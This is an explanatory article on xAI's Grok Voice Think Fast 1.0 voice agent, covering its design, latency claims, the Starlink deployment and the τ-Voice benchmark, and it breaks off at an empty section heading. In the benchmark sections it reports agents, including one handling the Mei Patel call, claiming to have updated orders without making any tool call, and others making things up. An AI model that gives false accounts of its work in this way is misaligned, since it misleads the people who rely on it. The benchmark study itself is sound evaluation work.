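# Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0: xAI's voice agent, its benchmark scores and its use on Starlink's phone line

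## What did xAI release in April 2026, and what is a voice agent?

Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 is an AI model that holds spoken conversations and can operate other software while it talks. The American company xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, released it on 23 April 2026. Grok is xAI's chatbot and the family of models behind it. xAI's launch announcement, *Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0* (2026), lists customer support, phone sales, appointment booking and restaurant reservations among the model's uses.

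xAI released the model to developers through an API (application programming interface), not as a new app. The API lets developers' programs send audio and instructions to xAI's computers and get audio back. A restaurant that wanted Grok to take its bookings would still have to write or buy a program to connect the model to its phone line and reservation book.

xAI said the model supports more than 25 languages. The announcement gives no results for any one of them, so the number tells a buyer little about how well the model copes with a particular language on a bad line. Two larger claims carried the launch. One was first place on τ-Voice (the Greek letter is tau), a benchmark of simulated customer-service calls from the company Sierra, with a score of 67.3%. The other was that Grok answered the sales and support line of Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's rocket company SpaceX,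 and settled 70% of support inquiries there without a human agent.

xAI's announcement is dated 23 April, though some reports put the release a day or more later. The company's post on the social network X, xAI's *Introducing Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0* (2026), went out at 22:23 UTC on the 23rd, when it was mid-afternoon in California and already the morning of 24 April in Tokyo. News coverage also trailed by a day, so an article's publication date can be mistaken for the release date. The Tech Outlook's *xAI officially introduces Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0* (2026), for example, is dated 24 April and correctly says the launch was "yesterday".

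### What a voice agent does

A voice agent is an AI system that talks with a person and can act for them by calling software tools. During the conversation, it can open the caller's account, move a booking or order a spare part. This ability to act separates it from older phone technology, such as recorded menus ("press 2 for billing"), which send the caller somewhere else, and chatbots with a voice, which can answer questions.

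It does this through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request from the model to outside software, containing a tool's name and the values to give it. The developer's program receives the request, runs or rejects it, and returns the result, which the model uses in its next sentence. The model doesn't access the database directly.

Developers tell the model beforehand which tools it can use. xAI's *Grok Voice Agent API* (2025), the announcement of an earlier voice product, includes a short sample set-up with one line of instructions ("You're an in-car assistant for Tesla"), a choice of voice, and three tools: web search, a search of posts on X, and a navigation search. The same model could book haircuts if developers gave it different instructions and tools.

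### Two ways to build one

Suppose a caller needs a replacement router and tells the agent: "Send it to fourteen, no, forty Birch Road."

A cascaded system handles this with three programs in sequence. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text. If it transcribes the words correctly, the text is "Send it to 14, no, 40 Birch Road". A text model, like those used in ordinary chatbots, infers that the second number replaces the first and issues a tool call to look up 40 Birch Road. The lookup returns the full address with town and postcode. The text model then writes a sentence asking the caller to confirm the address, and a speech synthesis program turns the sentence into sound.

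The weak spot is the handover from the recogniser to the text model, because the text model receives only words, not sound. "Fourteen" and "forty" are easy to confuse on a phone line, and if the recogniser picks the wrong one, the text model has no recording to check. Names are even harder to get right. xAI, which sells speech recognition as a separate product, published a sample in *Grok Speech to Text and Text to Speech APIs* (2026) in which other recognisers turned the Irish name Oisin MacGiolla Phadraigh into "Oysen Magilla Fadrig". A text model that received this would look up the customer under the wrong name.

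The same announcement gives word error rates, roughly the share of words that a recogniser gets wrong. For names, numbers and similar details in phone calls, xAI reported 5.0% for its own product and between 12.0% and 21.3% for three competitors. xAI made this comparison itself, so the ranking deserves some caution. Even at 5.0%, about one word in twenty is wrong when it reaches the next stage, and a delivery or a refund can depend on these details.

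A speech-to-speech model does all of this itself, taking in audio and producing audio. In the Birch Road case, the model receives the sound of the sentence, so it can still use the stress on "forty" and the hesitation before it when it chooses a number. The tool call is the same as before, since an address database needs text either way. xAI's launch announcement includes a similar demonstration, in which a speaker corrects an address partway through and the model calls an address lookup with the corrected version, then reads the full address back for confirmation.

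Grok Voice is of this second kind. LiveKit, whose software connects voice agents to calls, described it in *Introducing the Grok Voice Agent API in partnership with xAI* as a single voice-to-voice model that processes tone as well as words and can laugh, whisper or sigh in its replies. *xAI Voice Agent (Realtime API)*, part of the documentation for LiteLLM, a program that links developers to many AI models, also lists Think Fast 1.0 as speech-to-speech. LiveKit also suggested that an agent built on Grok could detect frustration in a caller's voice and adjust to it. That is plausible for a model that processes sound, but LiveKit offered no test of it.

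"Single model" describes the path from incoming sound to outgoing sound, and other software still runs around it. In December 2025 xAI said it had trained several components for its voice system, including a voice activity detector, which judges whether anyone is speaking, and a tokenizer, which converts input into the small units that a model processes.

Cascaded systems also have advantages. Each stage leaves text that an engineer can read when a call goes wrong, and a company can replace one part without changing the others. xAI's technology is available for these systems too. Telnyx, which sells phone and voice services to developers, offers Grok's speech recogniser and synthetic voices as separate parts for custom systems.

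### Delay, interruption and "mm-hmm"

The two designs also differ in speed, usually measured by time to first audio, the delay between the end of the caller's speech and the first sound of the reply. All three stages of a cascaded system add to this delay, although a well-built system starts each stage before the previous one finishes. xAI claimed an average of less than one second for its December 2025 product. LiveKit put the figure at less than 700 milliseconds and credited the single-model design. Both figures predate Think Fast 1.0, for which xAI promised "snappy responses" in April without giving a time.

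A voice agent has to reply at the right moment as well as quickly. Deciding who speaks when is called turn-taking. A crude solution is to wait for a fixed period of silence, but a short wait makes the agent interrupt a caller who has paused to find an account number, and a long one slows every exchange.

People on the phone manage better, partly because they listen while they talk. Engineers call this full duplex, unlike a walkie-talkie, where one side must finish before the other can start. A full-duplex agent keeps processing the caller's audio while it speaks, so the caller can interrupt it, which is known as barge-in. xAI's product page, *Grok Voice*, advertises both full duplex and barge-in.

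With full duplex, a voice agent has to distinguish interruptions from backchannels, the linguistic term for small sounds such as "mm-hmm" or "right" that listeners make to show they are listening, not to take over. An agent that treats a backchannel as an interruption will stop in the middle of an explanation. It can also make the opposite error and treat "wait" as a backchannel, talking over a caller who has just spotted a mistake. The sounds are short and similar, and the agent has to decide within a fraction of a second.

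### From the car to the phone line

Grok had a voice mode well before April 2026. When xAI presented its Grok 4 model in July 2025, its researchers also demonstrated a new voice mode. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) called it more responsive and natural than the existing one, though it had trouble with a request for an opera about Diet Coke. At that stage, people used Grok's voice in xAI's own products.

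Outside developers got access on 17 December 2025, when xAI released the Grok Voice Agent API. xAI said the API ran on the same technology as Grok Voice in its mobile apps and in Tesla cars. It called Tesla, the carmaker that Musk also runs, a "critical design partner" and said Grok was in millions of its vehicles. Developers could add their own tools to xAI's built-in search of the web and X. xAI also made the API compatible with the specification of OpenAI's competing Realtime API, which made switching easier for developers who had already built a voice agent on OpenAI's models.

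LiveKit wrote in its post on the December launch that Grok was already serving customers at large scale on the Tesla and Starlink support lines. Grok had therefore been answering Starlink's callers for at least four months when Think Fast 1.0 came out.

On 17 April 2026 xAI began selling speech-to-text and text-to-speech, the first and last stages of a cascaded system, as separate APIs. (Enterprise DNA (2026) gives the date as 18 April.) On 23 April it released Think Fast 1.0, which replaced Grok Voice Fast 1.0 as its flagship. Think Fast 1.0 remained the flagship for about three months, until its successor arrived on 29 July, according to Basenor's *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0* (2026).

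### One owner, three names

SpaceX bought xAI in early February 2026 (Gerut, 2 February 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*), and xAI became its subsidiary. xAI had bought X in March 2025, so the merger put Grok, Starlink and X into one company (Condon and O'Brien, 2026, *Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale*). Before the merger, SpaceX had been one of xAI's first corporate customers, according to *xAI Blasts Off*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

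When Think Fast 1.0 came out in April, xAI and its showcase customer, Starlink, had the same owner. In the announcement, xAI wrote of "tight collaboration with partners like Starlink" but did not mention the ownership. Starlink's use of the product is weaker evidence of quality than if an independent company had picked it over several rivals and paid for it, because a division that uses its sister company's product may have had little choice. Tesla, the other big customer that xAI put forward, was not at arm's length either. It is a separate company, but it shares a chief executive with SpaceX and held preferred stock in xAI at the time of the merger. The Starlink calls still came from paying customers with real faults to fix, which no benchmark can offer.

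xAI has changed its name since the launch. On 6 May 2026, Musk wrote that xAI would be "dissolved as a separate company" and become SpaceXAI, as Bernama's *Musk Says XAI To No Longer Operate As Separate Company* (2026) reported. The company's X account switched to the new name on 6 July, with a post that Gizmodo (2026) reproduced. The next day, Moon's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) treated the change as official. By 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) was crediting a new text model, Grok 4.5, to SpaceXAI.

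The second name change followed a speech by President Donald Trump, who told the UN General Assembly in September that US documents would replace "artificial" with "super" in the name of the technology. On 4 October a user on X asked Musk about renaming SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and Musk replied that the company would. KSL's *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, a Reuters report, noted that he gave no timetable. On 28 October *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program* (Kovar, 2026) described a new sales programme called the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network, or SpaceXSI for short. The names xAI, SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI all refer to the developer of Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, which was still calling itself xAI when it released the model.

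## How does the model listen, reason and act during a call?

Two xAI documents for developers show what passes between the caller, the developer's program and xAI's servers during a call. *Speech to Speech API* is a guide from the months when Think Fast 1.0 was the flagship, and *Realtime Speech to Speech* lists the messages that the program and the servers can send each other. The example here is again the caller who wants a router sent to "fourteen, no, forty Birch Road", a call like the one in xAI's address demonstration.

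### One call, message by message

The developer's program starts by opening a WebSocket to xAI's servers, a connection that stays open so that either side can send a message at any time. The program then sends the settings for the call: the written instructions, the voice, the list of tools and the audio format. Phone calls normally use 8,000 sound samples per second, against xAI's default of 24,000, so the model receives less detail from the caller's voice than it would from an app. The loss is greatest at high frequencies, which help to tell an "s" from an "f".

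Before the conversation starts, the program can play a fixed sentence, such as a notice that the call is being recorded. A speech synthesiser reads it out without involving the model. The developer can also make the sentence uninterruptible, so that the server discards anything the caller says until it ends.

The program sends the caller's audio in small pieces, and a voice activity detector on xAI's server checks them for speech. The turn ends when the caller has been silent for a set time, which the developer can set from zero to ten seconds. If the setting is 0.3 seconds and a caller says "Send it to fourteen," then pauses for half a second before correcting the number, the server would end the turn and treat the wrong number as a finished request. A setting of one second would keep the correction in the same turn, but every reply would then start at least a second after the caller stopped.

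This timer does not quite fit xAI's description of Grok Voice as full duplex. The server keeps listening while it sends speech and stops the reply if the caller interrupts, but with these settings it starts a reply after a set length of silence. OpenAI uses the term for something more demanding. Its *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a model that chooses many times per second whether to speak, wait or interrupt, and lists mistaken pauses among the faults of older models that relied on silence. Developers can switch off xAI's detector and have their own program mark the end of each turn.

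When the turn ends, the server adds the caller's audio to the conversation and starts a reply. It also produces a transcript. Developers can make the transcript more accurate by supplying up to 100 unusual terms, such as product names. If all goes well, the model settles on number 40 and issues a tool call. The program receives a message containing the tool's name, the address and an identifier. It runs the lookup, returns the result under the same identifier and prompts the model to continue.

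The model can also speak before a tool call, saying something like "Let me check that address." The server sends all the audio for that sentence before it sends the tool call. The lookup may finish while the caller is still listening, so xAI tells developers to wait until the sentence has finished playing before they request the next reply. Otherwise the two would play over each other. If a request needs several lookups, the program must return every result before it asks the model to continue, or the model will answer from only some of them. xAI's built-in tools, such as web search, run on its own servers and need none of this handling.

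Finally, the model reads the full address back. This does more than the lookup to prevent a wrong delivery, because if Birch Road has a number 14, the lookup succeeds even when 14 is the wrong number, and only the caller can catch the mistake. A caller who hears the wrong number will probably interrupt. The program can then report how many milliseconds of the reply it had played, and the server deletes the rest from the conversation's history. Otherwise, the history would contain the complete address even though the caller heard only part of it.

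### Why reasoning usually delays speech

A language model generates its output one token at a time. To reason, it first works through the problem in tokens that the user doesn't see or hear, then generates an answer based on them. This helps with questions that take several steps, but it also takes time. A model that generates 100 tokens per second and spends 200 of them on reasoning would leave two seconds of silence before its first word. That delay hardly matters in a chat window, but on the phone it makes people start asking whether anyone is there.

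GPT-Realtime-2, a speech-to-speech model that OpenAI released in May 2026, is slower but more accurate when it reasons more. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model took 1.12 seconds to produce its first audio at its lowest reasoning level and 2.33 seconds at the high level. Between those levels, its accuracy on Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 spoken reasoning questions, rose from 71.8% to 96.6%.

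xAI says its model avoids this trade-off. In the launch announcement, xAI wrote that Think Fast 1.0 reasons "in the background" with "no impact on response latency". The later post xAI's *Introducing Grok Voice 2.0*, about the successor that developers also know as Think Fast 2.0, is more specific: Grok Voice models "reason through queries while speaking".

The idea is sound in principle, because a spoken sentence lasts several seconds and a computer can generate the audio faster than it plays. The model could begin with "Let me check that address for you", reason while the caller hears it, and have the tool call ready by the end of the sentence.

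But reasoning while speaking can't improve the words the caller has already heard. It suits replies that open with something harmless and get to the substance later. When a caller asks a yes-or-no question, the first word of the reply may be the whole answer, so the model has to reason before it speaks, stall, or guess.

### What the 1.25 seconds measure

In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published an average time to first audio of 1.25 seconds for Think Fast 1.0. A direct test of xAI's claim would be easy to run. It would compare the model's delays on the same questions with reasoning set to "high" (the default) and to "none", the only two options. The June announcement gives a single figure for the model, so only indirect comparisons are possible.

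Two of them are weak evidence against "no impact". The news site AIgazine reported that Artificial Analysis had measured a delay of 0.78 seconds for xAI's December 2025 voice agent, almost half a second shorter than Think Fast 1.0's. Think Fast 1.0's successor took 0.70 seconds, and xAI says it uses 40% as many reasoning tokens in a typical response. A shorter delay with less reasoning is what one would expect if reasoning caused part of the delay. But xAI may have changed much else between the models, including the hardware.

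xAI looks better when compared with its competitors. The table shows the time to first audio that Artificial Analysis measured in June, alongside the figures on its leaderboard in December.

| Model and reasoning setting | June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 0.82 s | 0.81 s |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 1.25 s | not listed |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (high) | 2.33 s | 1.14 s |
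| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (high) | 2.98 s | 2.99 s |

In June, Think Fast 1.0 began speaking in a little over half the time that GPT-Realtime-2 needed at its high setting, and in less than half the time of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. It still answered 97.1% of the Big Bench Audio questions correctly. Its reasoning therefore added little delay by the standards of that month, though the figures don't establish that it added none.

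xAI's advantage over OpenAI didn't last. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, GPT-Realtime-2 takes 1.14 seconds at high reasoning and 1.12 at minimal, so the penalty for reasoning has almost vanished. The figures for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and Gemini barely moved, which makes a change in the test an unlikely explanation. OpenAI may have made the service faster, or the model may now say something before it reasons. Either way, a delay belongs to a service at a particular date as much as to a model.

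The measure also stops at the first sound. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* defines time to first audio as the average time a model takes to generate its first audio token on the Big Bench Audio questions. A reply that opens with "Let's work through this" can score as well for speed as one that opens with the answer. The accuracy score doesn't penalise replies that reach the answer slowly either. In May 2026 Artificial Analysis changed its grading to recognise correct final answers more reliably in long replies, including those that discuss wrong options first. A model could therefore score well on both measures by starting to talk early and working out the answer aloud, even though the caller might wait several more seconds for anything useful.

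The questions are puzzles about logic, counting and directions, read by 23 synthetic voices and answered without tools, so they aren't much like phone calls either. On a call, easier requests might get faster replies, but lookups would add delays. An average also doesn't show the occasional very slow reply, which callers remember.

On a real call, transmission, buffering and audio coding add about an eighth of a second, according to rough figures in *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* by Twilio, a company that connects software to phone networks. The silence timer adds to this if the 1.25 seconds exclude it, as the definition suggests. With a half-second timer, the caller would wait nearly 1.9 seconds in total. Twilio puts a complete, simple cascaded system at about 1.1 seconds, so Think Fast 1.0 with its reasoning on was not clearly faster than the older design.

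### Months with the letter X

xAI's launch announcement also includes a trick question: "Which months of the year are spelled with the letter X?" Think Fast 1.0 correctly answers that there are none. Under the label "Other Models", xAI shows the answer that only February is.

The wording makes the mistake more likely because it implies that at least one month qualifies. Spelling is also hard for language models. Their tokens usually stand for whole words or parts of words, so they don't get the individual letters directly, and in a speech model the sound of "February" doesn't contain its spelling. Reasoning helps because the model can check each of the twelve names.

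xAI explains the success by saying that the model reasons through edge cases "before responding". That is hard to square with reasoning in the background while the model talks. The reply begins with the word "None", so by then the model must already have settled on its answer. Either it reasoned first, which takes at least some time, or it got the first word right without the reasoning. The example illustrates careful answers better than it illustrates reasoning with no delay.

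The example is weak evidence even that the model answers carefully. xAI chose the prompt, and it didn't name the other models or say whether their reasoning was switched on. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and xAI didn't report how many times it asked this one or how many other trick questions it tried. If two equally good models each answered twenty such questions, each would probably beat the other on a few, and either company could publish one that its model won. A few hundred such questions, each asked several times with reasoning on and off, would be far more informative. The thousand questions in Big Bench Audio come closer to that.

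### Other ways to combine reasoning and speech

With GPT-Realtime-2, OpenAI leaves the trade-off to the developer. The model has five levels of reasoning effort, from minimal to "xhigh", and the default is low. A restaurant could choose a low level for bookings, while a technical helpline might accept longer pauses for better answers. But the developer usually has to choose a level before knowing how hard the caller's question will be. To reassure callers that the line hasn't gone dead during a pause, the model can say "let me check that" before it answers, or describe a tool call in progress with a phrase such as "checking your calendar", though this doesn't shorten the wait.

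GPT-Live, which OpenAI brought to ChatGPT on 8 July 2026, uses a voice model to run the conversation and a second model, at launch GPT-5.5, to answer harder questions. The voice model keeps talking while the second model works, then gives the result. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, also from DeepLearning.AI, the two share the conversation's context but run separately, so OpenAI can replace the second model whenever it has a better one. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2% at high reasoning, against 45.3% for OpenAI's previous voice mode. OpenAI compared it only with that predecessor, so the result is better evidence of the value of a strong second model than of how GPT-Live's design compares with competing ones.

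The hand-off is the weak point of this arrangement, because if the voice model fails to recognise a hard question, the caller gets the voice model's own answer. When Artificial Analysis tests GPT-Live on customer-service calls, it uses Sierra's default set-up, which gives the voice model extra instructions to pass reasoning and tool calls to the second model. No other model on the leaderboard gets such instructions, which suggests that GPT-Live can't yet be relied on to delegate unprompted. GPT-Live isn't especially quick to start speaking either. Its two versions on the December leaderboard took 1.24 and 1.34 seconds, about as long as Think Fast 1.0 took in June.

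xAI describes Think Fast 2.0 as a model that reasons in parallel with its own speech. It calls this characteristic "unique" to Grok Voice, which is true only in a narrow sense. GPT-Live also talks while reasoning goes on, although a separate model does the reasoning, and Alibaba had earlier trained a text-generating "thinker" and a speaking "talker" together in Qwen2.5-Omni.

xAI also announced that version 2.0 reasons more briefly, transcribes more accurately and talks more naturally. xAI says tool calls usually run before the agent finishes its first sentence, because the model needs fewer reasoning tokens. For the Birch Road caller, the full address could be ready when the agent finishes saying "Let me look that up." Version 1.0 reasoned for longer, which probably left more callers waiting in silence at that point. Time to first audio would not include that pause, because the agent has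 already spoken, and xAI published no tool-call timings for either version.

### What xAI has not disclosed

xAI has not published the size of Think Fast 1.0, its architecture or its training data. OpenAI keeps the same details of GPT-Realtime-2 and GPT-Live to itself, so this is ordinary secrecy for the industry. It does mean that nobody outside xAI can check how the background reasoning works. One model might alternate between reasoning and speech, or generate both side by side, or a second model might do the reasoning as in GPT-Live. xAI's wording favours a single model but doesn't rule out the last possibility.

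It is also not entirely clear how the model's reply becomes speech. xAI lets developers correct a mispronounced name by swapping it for a phonetic spelling, such as "Acme Mobull" for "Acme Mobile". According to xAI's guide, the swap happens in the model's output before text-to-speech, and the transcript keeps the original spelling. The same voices also work in xAI's separate text-to-speech product. Both details suggest that the reply is text at some stage before a synthesiser speaks it.

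If so, Think Fast 1.0 would be a hybrid that takes in sound directly but speaks much as a cascaded system does. It could still use the stress on "forty" to choose the right house number, but the tone of its reply would depend partly on the synthesiser. This inference from the documentation conflicts with LiveKit's account of a single model that produces its own expressive speech. A model can also generate text and sound together, in which case xAI could apply the spelling change without relying entirely on a separate synthesiser.

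xAI has disclosed even less about the model's training. For instance, it didn't say in its April announcement whether the collaboration with Starlink included training on recordings of customers' calls.

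## How does the τ-Voice benchmark test a voice agent?

τ-Voice gives a voice agent a standard set of calls to handle and counts how many it gets right, so outsiders can test Think Fast 1.0 without knowing how it works. The benchmark came out in March 2026 as part of a larger release, which Sierra's *τ³-Bench* describes. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and tests one voice model each from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The xAI model was the company's December 2025 voice agent. Think Fast 1.0 appeared five weeks after the paper, so the paper's results are the baseline for the score in xAI's launch announcement.

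### An invented shop and its customers

The 278 tasks of version 1.0 take place at three invented companies: 114 at a shop, 50 at an airline and 114 at a telecom provider. Sierra originally wrote them for agents that chat in text. According to Sierra's later blog post *τ-voice*, the voice version uses the same tasks, tools and policy documents, so a voice agent's score can be compared with a chatbot's. Before the March release, Sierra corrected some of the old tasks, including several whose official solutions were wrong.

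For each task, the agent gets a policy document and a set of tools that read or change a simulated database. The shop's policy is several pages long. The agent has to identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code, before it does anything else. It must list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it. It can change the items in an order only once, so if it forgets one, it can't change that item later.

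One rule from the text version fits phone calls badly because it forbids the agent to talk to the customer and make a tool call at the same time. Taken literally, it rules out the "let me check that" voice agents say to fill the silence during a lookup. But τ-Voice grades the result of the phone call, so breaking this rule doesn't directly lower an agent's score.

The language model GPT-4.1 writes the simulated caller's words from a short scenario that gives the reason for the call and the facts the caller knows or has forgotten. The model is instructed to start vaguely, give details only when the agent asks for them, and read out names and numbers one character at a time. If the agent goes silent, the caller asks whether anyone is there, and hangs up after two such attempts.

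When the call ends, another program compares the database with the state that a correct solution would have produced. The agent can take any route to that state. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the caller something, such as a price, and a language model judges whether it did. A call passes only if it meets both conditions, according to the entry in Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau-Voice*, and there is no partial credit. τ-Voice uses a language model for this check because people say the same number in many ways, whereas the text benchmark looked for exact strings. Sierra's later description of the voice and text evaluators as identical is therefore slightly too strong.

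### Ticks of 200 milliseconds

A live phone call would leave GPT-4.1 very little time to decide what the caller says next or whether to interrupt, so τ-Voice divides the call into ticks of 200 milliseconds. In each tick, the agent and the caller both send exactly 200 milliseconds of speech or silence, which allows them to talk over each other. A three-minute call takes about 900 ticks. If the agent produces speech faster than it can play, the surplus waits in a buffer. When the caller interrupts, the program discards the surplus, so the caller never hears the rest of the sentence.

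The program can pause between ticks without affecting the agent, because the voice services of OpenAI, Google and xAI measure time by the audio they have received, not by the clock. For example, a service that waits for half a second of silence before replying will wait for two and a half ticks of silent audio, whether that audio takes half a second or ten seconds to arrive. GPT-4.1 can therefore take as long as it needs to decide the caller's next move. It rarely needs more than about 1.5 seconds, and the agents behaved as before when Ray and colleagues added artificial delays of five seconds.

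This also makes the test repeatable, because agents tested with the same starting settings hear the same car horn at the same moment of the call. The language models on both ends still vary from run to run, so the conversations differ. The test's tools answer instantly, whereas a real company's database can keep a caller waiting.

### Clean and Realistic calls

Ray and colleagues ran every task under two conditions, Clean and Realistic. Both apply standard phone compression to the caller's voice. In the Clean condition, the caller has one of two American voices, there is no background noise, and nobody interrupts the agent.

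The Realistic condition adds three kinds of difficulty:

- **Accents.** The caller has one of five other synthetic voices: a woman in her eighties, or a speaker from Dhaka, Sichuan, Senegal or Maharashtra.
- **Noise and a bad line.** Chatter, television or traffic runs in the background. About once a minute there is a sudden sound such as a siren or a barking dog, sometimes louder than the caller. A fifth of the caller's utterances are muffled, and the line drops about 2% of the audio in gaps of 150 milliseconds, long enough to swallow a letter from a spelled-out name.
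- **Turn-taking.** While the agent talks, language models decide every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt or say "mm-hmm". The caller also coughs, sneezes and speaks to other people in the room.

### What the scores measure

The main score is pass@1, the share of tasks the agent completes on a single attempt. The overall score is the average of the three companies' scores. Because the airline has only 50 tasks, each one moves the overall score by 0.67 points, compared with 0.29 for each shop task.

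Three further measures describe how the agent behaves in conversation. Responsiveness is the average of the share of the caller's turns that get a reply and the share of the caller's interruptions that make the agent stop within two seconds. The interruption rate is the number of times the agent starts talking before the caller has finished, as a percentage of the caller's turns. It can exceed 100% if the agent cuts in more than once per turn. Selectivity is the average share that the agent correctly ignores across three kinds of sound: backchannels, coughs and sneezes, and remarks to other people.

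The three systems had these scores on Realistic calls in March 2026:

| System | Responsiveness | Interruption rate | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| xAI (December 2025 model) | 83% | 84% | 57% |
| OpenAI (GPT-Realtime-1.5) | 100% | 14% | 6% |
| Google (Gemini Live 2.5 Flash) | 69% | 21% | 54% |

It is hard for an agent to be both responsive and selective. One that stops at every sound will never miss a real interruption but will also stop for every sneeze, and OpenAI's model behaved roughly this way. xAI's model ignored 93% of backchannels but only 21% of remarks to other people.

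The worst figure in the table for callers is the 84% interruption rate of xAI's model, which cut in almost once per turn. Even on Clean calls its rate was 44%, against 1% for OpenAI's. A short silence timer could explain this, but the paper doesn't test the cause. Interruptions don't count against pass@1 unless they lead to a mistake, and xAI's model had the highest overall pass rate of the three.

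### Mei Patel's jigsaw

Ray and colleagues published the full transcript of one failed call to the shop, in which Google's model was the agent. The caller, Mei Patel, has ordered a 1,000-piece jigsaw and now thinks it is too hard for her child, so she wants the easiest one with the fewest pieces. She may also have mistyped her address, and wants it corrected in her profile and on all her orders. She doesn't remember her email address. Her synthetic voice has a Sichuan accent, and she is calling from a busy street.

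To pass, the agent has to make four changes to the database: put the right address in her profile and on each of two pending orders, and swap the puzzle.

The agent starts talking while she is still explaining the problem. Then it searches for an account under "pat.doe@example.com", an address she never gave, and finds nothing. She spells her name and gives her zip code, and a second search succeeds after one minute, a third of the way through the call.

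The agent asks the customer which problem to tackle first. She picks the jigsaw, and the agent says nothing for five seconds, until she speaks again. When she says "Give me a moment" to somebody else, the agent replies to her. It correctly keeps talking when she says "mm-hmm". Eventually it finds the right order, mentions that there are 500-piece puzzles and asks whether she would like one. She says yes, the agent is silent for another five seconds, and she moves on to her address. The agent never makes the tool call for the exchange.

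The agent handles the address better at first. It reads out 443 Maple Drive, she corrects the number to 445, and it updates her profile. She then asks for the same change on all her orders. The agent mentions only one of her two orders, offers to update it and, after she agrees, tells her it has done so, though it has made no tool call. She thanks it and hangs up just before three minutes.

The agent made one of the four changes and scored zero, the same score as if it had made none. Someone who read only the conversation could easily think the address issue had been resolved, which is the best argument for grading by the database. The simulated caller also contributed to the failure, because she didn't ask whether the puzzle exchange had gone through, as many real customers would have.

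### The results of March 2026

For the voice agents, the table gives the Clean score first and the Realistic score second.

| Tasks | GPT-5 (text) | GPT-4.1 (text) | xAI | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Retail | 81% | 76% | 48% / 39% | 71% / 45% | 45% / 30% |
| Airline | 83% | 53% | 46% / 36% | 48% / 40% | 28% / 30% |
| Telecom | 90% | 34% | 58% / 40% | 28% / 21% | 20% / 18% |
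| Average | 85% | 54% | 51% / 38% | 49% / 35% | 31% / 26% |

GPT-5, working in text, completed 85% of the tasks. The voice agents completed 31–51% of them on Clean calls and 26–38% on Realistic ones. xAI's December model was the best voice agent on average, completing about half of the tasks on Clean calls and fewer than two in five on Realistic ones.

The lay summary of *τ-Voice* at ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, goes too far in attributing the gap between text and voice largely to voice itself. GPT-5 works in text, but it also reasons before it replies. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason, scored 54%, only three points above xAI's Clean score. Sierra has since credited reasoning for the jump to Think Fast 1.0's 67% in April, which also suggests that much of the original gap had little to do with sound.

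The averages don't show that the better model varied by company. At the shop, where the agent has to catch names, email addresses and order numbers, GPT-4.1 beat xAI's voice model by 28 points on Clean calls. At the telecom provider, xAI's model beat GPT-4.1 by 24. Because the models differ, the comparison can't isolate the effect of using voice instead of text, but voice seems to lower scores most where the agent has to write down exactly what it hears.

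xAI's lead over OpenAI also came entirely from telecom, and the overall difference of two or three points is too small to mean much. Ray and colleagues ran the retail tasks twice. OpenAI's model scored 71% on Clean calls in the main results and 67.5% over both runs together, which implies about 64% in the second. If the same model on the same tasks can move by seven points, a lead of three is well within reach of luck.

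### The 18-point loss from accents

Ray and colleagues added accents, noise and turn-taking to the Clean retail calls one at a time to find out which part of the Realistic condition lowered scores. Noise lowered the score of xAI's model by two points. Accents lowered it by 18 points, from 48% to 30%, the largest effect of any single factor on any of the three models. With accents, OpenAI's model lost 11 points and Google's lost one.

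A gap that wide between xAI and Google is a warning for a company whose customers have many accents, but its exact size is less reliable. xAI's model scored 30% with accents alone, but 39% with accents, noise and interruptions together. Ray and colleagues suggest that the other two factors partly compensate for the accents. It is hard to see why noise such as a siren would help, and the difference is only about ten tasks out of 114, so chance probably explains at least some of it.

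The accent test also mixes accents with other differences between the voices. Ray and colleagues gave the speech synthesiser a written description of each voice, and they described the caller from Dhaka as speaking slowly and sounding far away. The caller from Maharashtra has faint room noise in the background. Because each accent has only one voice, nobody can tell how much of xAI's loss came from the accent and how much from the distance, the pace or some quirk of that voice.

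### Why 91 calls failed

Two people went through 91 failed calls and marked the first serious error in each. They agreed on 84% of the calls at first and settled the rest by discussion. The agent made the first serious error in 77 calls, and the simulated caller made it in the other 14, for example by misstating the request or hanging up too early.

Of the agent's 77 errors, 29 were logical, such as changing the wrong item or losing track of a request. Another 26 were transcription errors. In 12 cases the agent made something up, and in the remaining 10 it went silent or ran out of time.

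Many calls failed at the very start, when the agent had to identify the customer. Agents misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them letter by letter, as Sierra's instructions had told the agents to request, and they could do nothing else without an account. Later in the calls, agents claimed to have done things that they hadn't. One told a caller "I've updated your shipping address" without making any tool call, as the agent did with one of Mei Patel's orders. This is arguably worse than failing to identify a customer, because the caller may not know that anything is wrong.

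These counts don't represent voice failures in general. Ray and colleagues picked tasks that two text models could do and most voice agents could not, or that most voice agents passed on Clean calls and failed on Realistic ones. This excluded tasks that were too hard for all the models, and so probably left out some logical errors. The counts also combine all three companies' models, so they don't show which mistakes xAI's model made most often.

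### What the simulated caller gets wrong

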